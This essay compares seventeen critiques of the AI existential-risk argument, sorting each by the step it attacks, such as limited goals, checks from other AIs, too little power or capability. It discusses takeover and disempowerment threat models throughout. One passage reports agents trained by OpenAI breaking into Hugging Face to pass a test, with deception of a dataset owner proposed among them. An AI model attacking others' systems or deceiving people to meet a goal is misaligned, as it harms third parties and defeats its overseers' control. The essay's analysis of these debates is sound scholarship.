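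*Is the AI existential threat real—and can regulatory action prevent it?*, from Brookings, a research institute in Washington, addresses the same worries. It collects several scholars' views on the risks and the regulation needed to prevent them, so it would be misleading to say that it attacks one main step. Brookings' previous article on the subject, *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* (2025), argued that policymakers and researchers should spend most of their time on more urgent risks. But it also said that understanding the existential threat was crucial for policymakers, so it is more an argument about priorities than a denial of the risk.

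### Pinker and LeCun

Steven Pinker debated the subject in writing with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write *AI 2027*. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) calls most doom scenarios "preposterous". In the first of his four arguments, he denies that intelligence is a single quantity that one can extrapolate from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. He says any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

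In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) answers that his argument depends only on the common-sense claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 and that later models will be more intelligent still. He accepts that progress will level off eventually but sees no reason for it to stop just below human ability. He adds that the models best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without special training for each task.

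Pinker's record on this question is poor. In 2022, according to Aaronson's *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, Pinker was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities, and later models overcame many of them. But Alexander's comparison of models answers only half of Pinker's argument. A system can be better than people at every intellectual task and still need months of experiments to find out whether a new weapon works. This other half of the argument is close to what the RAND team and Grace say about power.

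In a passage that appears in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, Pinker says that a system pursuing one goal while ignoring all others would be "artificially stupid", and that no technologically sophisticated society would build it and give it power. He also thinks that, because intelligence and a will to power happen to go together in humans, people wrongly assume that intelligence brings a will to power.

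The Hugging Face break-in is a problem for the first of these claims, because OpenAI, a sophisticated company, trained agents that attacked another firm to pass a test. The agents were single-minded enough to do damage, though less so than the machines Pinker describes, since one of them vetoed a plan to deceive a dataset's owner. Nobody at OpenAI had set out to make them so single-minded.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the same point about the will to power in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article for Scientific American. They argued that evolution gave animals a survival instinct and some of them a drive to dominate, and that AI need not have either because it didn't evolve. The article is too old to be included in the count, but it would belong under limited goals. Its weakness is that instrumental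 convergence doesn't depend on an inherited drive.

In November, Pinker published a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a parody in Rand's voice, Robbins (2026) points out that Alexander and Pinker agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate but not ban it. On that reading, they disagree only about the nature of the machine, which supports listing Pinker under capability.

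### Erdil's doubt about speed

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in a podcast that Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Patel had expected them to disagree more sharply. They disagreed mainly about a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI research so much that progress becomes very rapid even with a fixed supply of computers. Erdil put the chance of one in the next three years at 10–20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

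Erdil expects such systems to arrive but questions how soon. His median date for full automation is 2040. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he and Tamay Besiroglu had expected AGI to take another three decades. Erdil therefore seems to have moved much closer to the people he disagrees with, although the two forecasts may not describe exactly the same event.

A 10–20% chance within three years is also too high for timing alone to be very comforting. In that case, the outcome would depend on the later steps and on the systems' goals. Patel says the second big disagreement is about how well future AIs would treat people, and how much it matters that today's mostly seem nice. Someone reassured by the behaviour of current models is trusting what training has produced so far, so Erdil's second doubt fits the training step best.

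### Seventeen texts and their steps

Two more texts complete the sample. In a 2024 interview with *El País*, which Swoboda and colleagues quote, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said she didn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Guive Assadi works for Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI labs. In the AXRP episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (Filan, 2026), he discusses why AIs might respect human property even if they had no fear of newer AIs replacing them.

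| Critic | Text | Main step | Second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Review of Carlsmith, 2021 | Checks from others | Limited goals |
| Garfinkel | Review of Carlsmith, 2021 | Limited goals | Training step |
| Grace | *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, 2022 | Limited goals | Too little power |
| Hanson | *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, 2023 | Checks from others | – |
| Belrose and Pope | *AI is easy to control*, 2023 | Training step | – |
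| Barnett | *Consider granting AIs freedom*, 2024 | Checks from others | – |
| Gallow | *Instrumental Divergence*, 2024 | Limited goals | – |
| Mitchell | Interview with *El País*, 2024 | Limited goals | – |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | *AI as Normal Technology*, 2025 | Too little power | Capability |
| Vermeer | *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, 2025 | Too little power | – |
| Thorstad | *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, 2026 | Limited goals | – |
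| Assadi | AXRP interview, 2026 | Checks from others | – |
| Franzen | VentureBeat commentary, 2026 | Limited goals | Checks from others |
| Korman | Quillette commentary, 2026 | None (priorities) | – |
| Pinker | Open letter, 2026 | Capability | Limited goals |
| Messer | Fortune commentary, 2026 | None (motives) | – |
| Erdil | Debate with Kokotajlo, 2026 | Capability | Training step |

Of the 17 critiques, only Belrose and Pope's is mainly an attack on the training step, though Garfinkel and Erdil raise it as a second doubt. Twelve mainly attack a later step: six are based on the AI having limited goals, four on others keeping it in check, and two on it having too little power. Two more are mainly about capability, and the last two don't attack any step.

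Much of this pattern comes from how the texts were selected. Nine of the ten contributions to the older dispute rest on a later step, but most of them were included because they discuss one. Only three of the other seven texts rest on a later step. None of those seven rests mainly on the training step either, but seven texts are far too few to show that critics who attack that step are rare.

Some of the labels are also debatable. Mitchell and Franzen both think a very intelligent AI would care about people, which could count as doubting that misaligned goals would arise at all. Garfinkel's low figure for alignment difficulty reflects two doubts, and either could be the main one. Moving all three to the training step would give that step four texts and leave nine in the later steps.

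### When critics attack more than one step

Seven of the texts also attack a second step. A second objection can make a sceptic's position much harder to refute, but only if it still holds when the first fails.

Franzen's two objections may not be independent. Suppose there is an 80% chance that powerful AIs would value humanity, and an 80% chance that friendly AIs could defeat a hostile one. If the two were independent, the chance that both protections fail would be 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. But if powerful AIs don't value humanity, there may be few friendly ones to help. If the second protection then had only a 30% chance of working, the chance that both fail would be 0.2 × 0.7 = 14%.

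Pinker's objections depend on each other less than Narayanan and Kapoor's do. The need for slow experiments would hold back an AI whether or not it wanted power, and an AI that didn't want power would be safe even if it needed no experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor's objections are linked because withholding power from AI systems is much easier if those systems never become far more capable than people with AI tools.

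A second objection can also make a text harder to answer. Someone who refutes Grace's argument about goals must still answer the argument about power. A critic who moves between the two in conversation may look evasive even though their view is consistent.

### Motives and priorities

Even if Korman and Messer were both right about the people who warn of catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe would be the same. The LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble Not the Apocalypse* (2026) likewise contrasts a financial danger with an existential one, although an economy can face both.

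Messer supports the charge about motives by arguing that people first predicted AI would destroy jobs, then switched in late 2023 to predicting the end of humanity when the first story stopped working. But Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage in 2014 and Carlsmith's report dates from 2021, both before the switch he describes. Messer also points out that unemployment in the United States stayed between 4.3% and 4.5% through 2025 and the first three quarters of 2026. Those figures are relevant to how quickly AI changes the economy but are very little evidence of what a misaligned system would do.

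Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies more directly that many company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that researchers without company ties are worried too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, over half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. This is a good answer to the claim that the warnings are marketing, but weaker evidence that they are correct, since sincere people can be wrong. Suspicion about motives also applies to both sides, since Assadi's employer sells to AI labs and Erdil works for one.

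Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument about priorities, which they call the Distraction Argument. According to this argument, talk of existential risk distracts people from the harm AI does today because it brings more hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they call for self-regulation, and turns the attention of companies and legislators towards the future. The conclusion is about attention, so someone who thinks catastrophe quite likely could accept it.

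They find no evidence that this talk caused the increase in investment. Funding for generative AI reached $25.2 billion, nearly eight times its 2022 level, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the worry. More investment could also pay for work on both present and future harms. Thorstad has made the distraction argument in a blog post and also doubts that AI would seek to disempower people, so the same person can make both kinds of criticism.

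### A survey that sorts doubts differently

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, cover a much larger literature. They separate denialists, who dismiss the dangers altogether, from sceptics, who accept some risk but doubt its extent. They then group objections by the kind of mistake they think lies behind each. Several of their groups mix doubts about different steps:

| Their group | An objection in it | Step it would have in the count |
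|---|---|---|
| Time | Superintelligence is hundreds of years away | Capability |
| Time | AI will fail in smaller ways first, and people will learn from this | Checks from others |
| Uncertainty | Intelligence is a messy collection of skills for particular tasks | Capability |
| Uncertainty | Catastrophe requires a long chain of events, any of which might not happen | Several |
| Priorities | Biased algorithms and lost privacy matter more | None |
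| Impossibility | Nobody can build a superintelligence | Capability |

Doubts about capability appear in three of these four groups, but only two of the 17 texts rest mainly on them. One likely reason is that many of the objections Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy collected come from the 2010s, when it was easier to believe that AI would stay narrow. They quote a claim that robots would never do creative work, for example. Progress since then has made such claims much harder to defend, so critics may have moved to later steps. The other reason is that so many of the 17 texts come from the dispute about those later steps. The two samples are too different for a comparison to separate these explanations.

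Their grouping also makes it easy to answer the wrong objection. To the point about a long chain of events, they reply that AI is already harmful and becomes more dangerous as it grows more sophisticated. That is true, and it rebuts a denialist, but a sceptic can agree that AI already does harm and still doubt that it could disempower humanity.

They assume throughout that scepticism is an error to correct. Yampolskiy (2021), an earlier survey also called *AI Risk Skepticism*, suggests ways to reduce it among AI researchers. A survey with that aim is a useful list of objections but a poor guide to which ones are sound.

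Kapoor and colleagues sort people differently, on two axes, according to how seriously they take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. They put many AI company leaders in the same quadrant as some of the industry's strongest critics, because both groups expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. On this chart, a sceptic who accepts rapid progress but doubts the later steps is far from one who thinks AI is mostly hype, even though both might put the risk of catastrophe at 1%.

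### Do philosophers, engineers and commentators differ?

The two academic philosophers in the count, Gallow and Thorstad, both base their objections on limited goals. Their training may explain this, since instrumental convergence is a claim about what rational agents would do, and philosophers have tools for testing such claims. But another philosopher, David Wallace, mainly doubted a different step, that alignment would be hard.

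The computer scientists and machine-learning researchers are more divided, so knowing how the systems work evidently doesn't settle which step is weakest. Belrose and Pope doubt the training step, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will get enough power, Mitchell doubts that its goals would be hostile, and Erdil doubts that a sudden leap in capability is close.

Hanson is an economist, Barnett writes about economics and Assadi writes about property rights. All three rely on others to keep AIs in check, and all three describe AIs as parties that trade and obey laws because it benefits them. Their views are not entirely independent, because critics read and persuade one another. For example, in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, Hanania says that conversations with Pinker and Hanson, "two of the smartest anti-doomers alive", shifted his views quite a bit.

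Franzen, Korman and Messer all wrote opinion pieces for general readers. Franzen attacks two steps, and Korman and Messer attack none. Such pieces may favour arguments about motives because those arguments need no technical background, but three pieces from a few weeks in one autumn aren't enough to establish that.

No superforecaster wrote any of the 17 texts. The closest evidence of their views comes from the panel that answered Carlsmith's questions. The panel gave disempowerment by far its lowest probability. As a group, its members resemble the critics who argue that AI would have too little power or that others would keep it in check, but the probability doesn't show which of the two reasons they had in mind.
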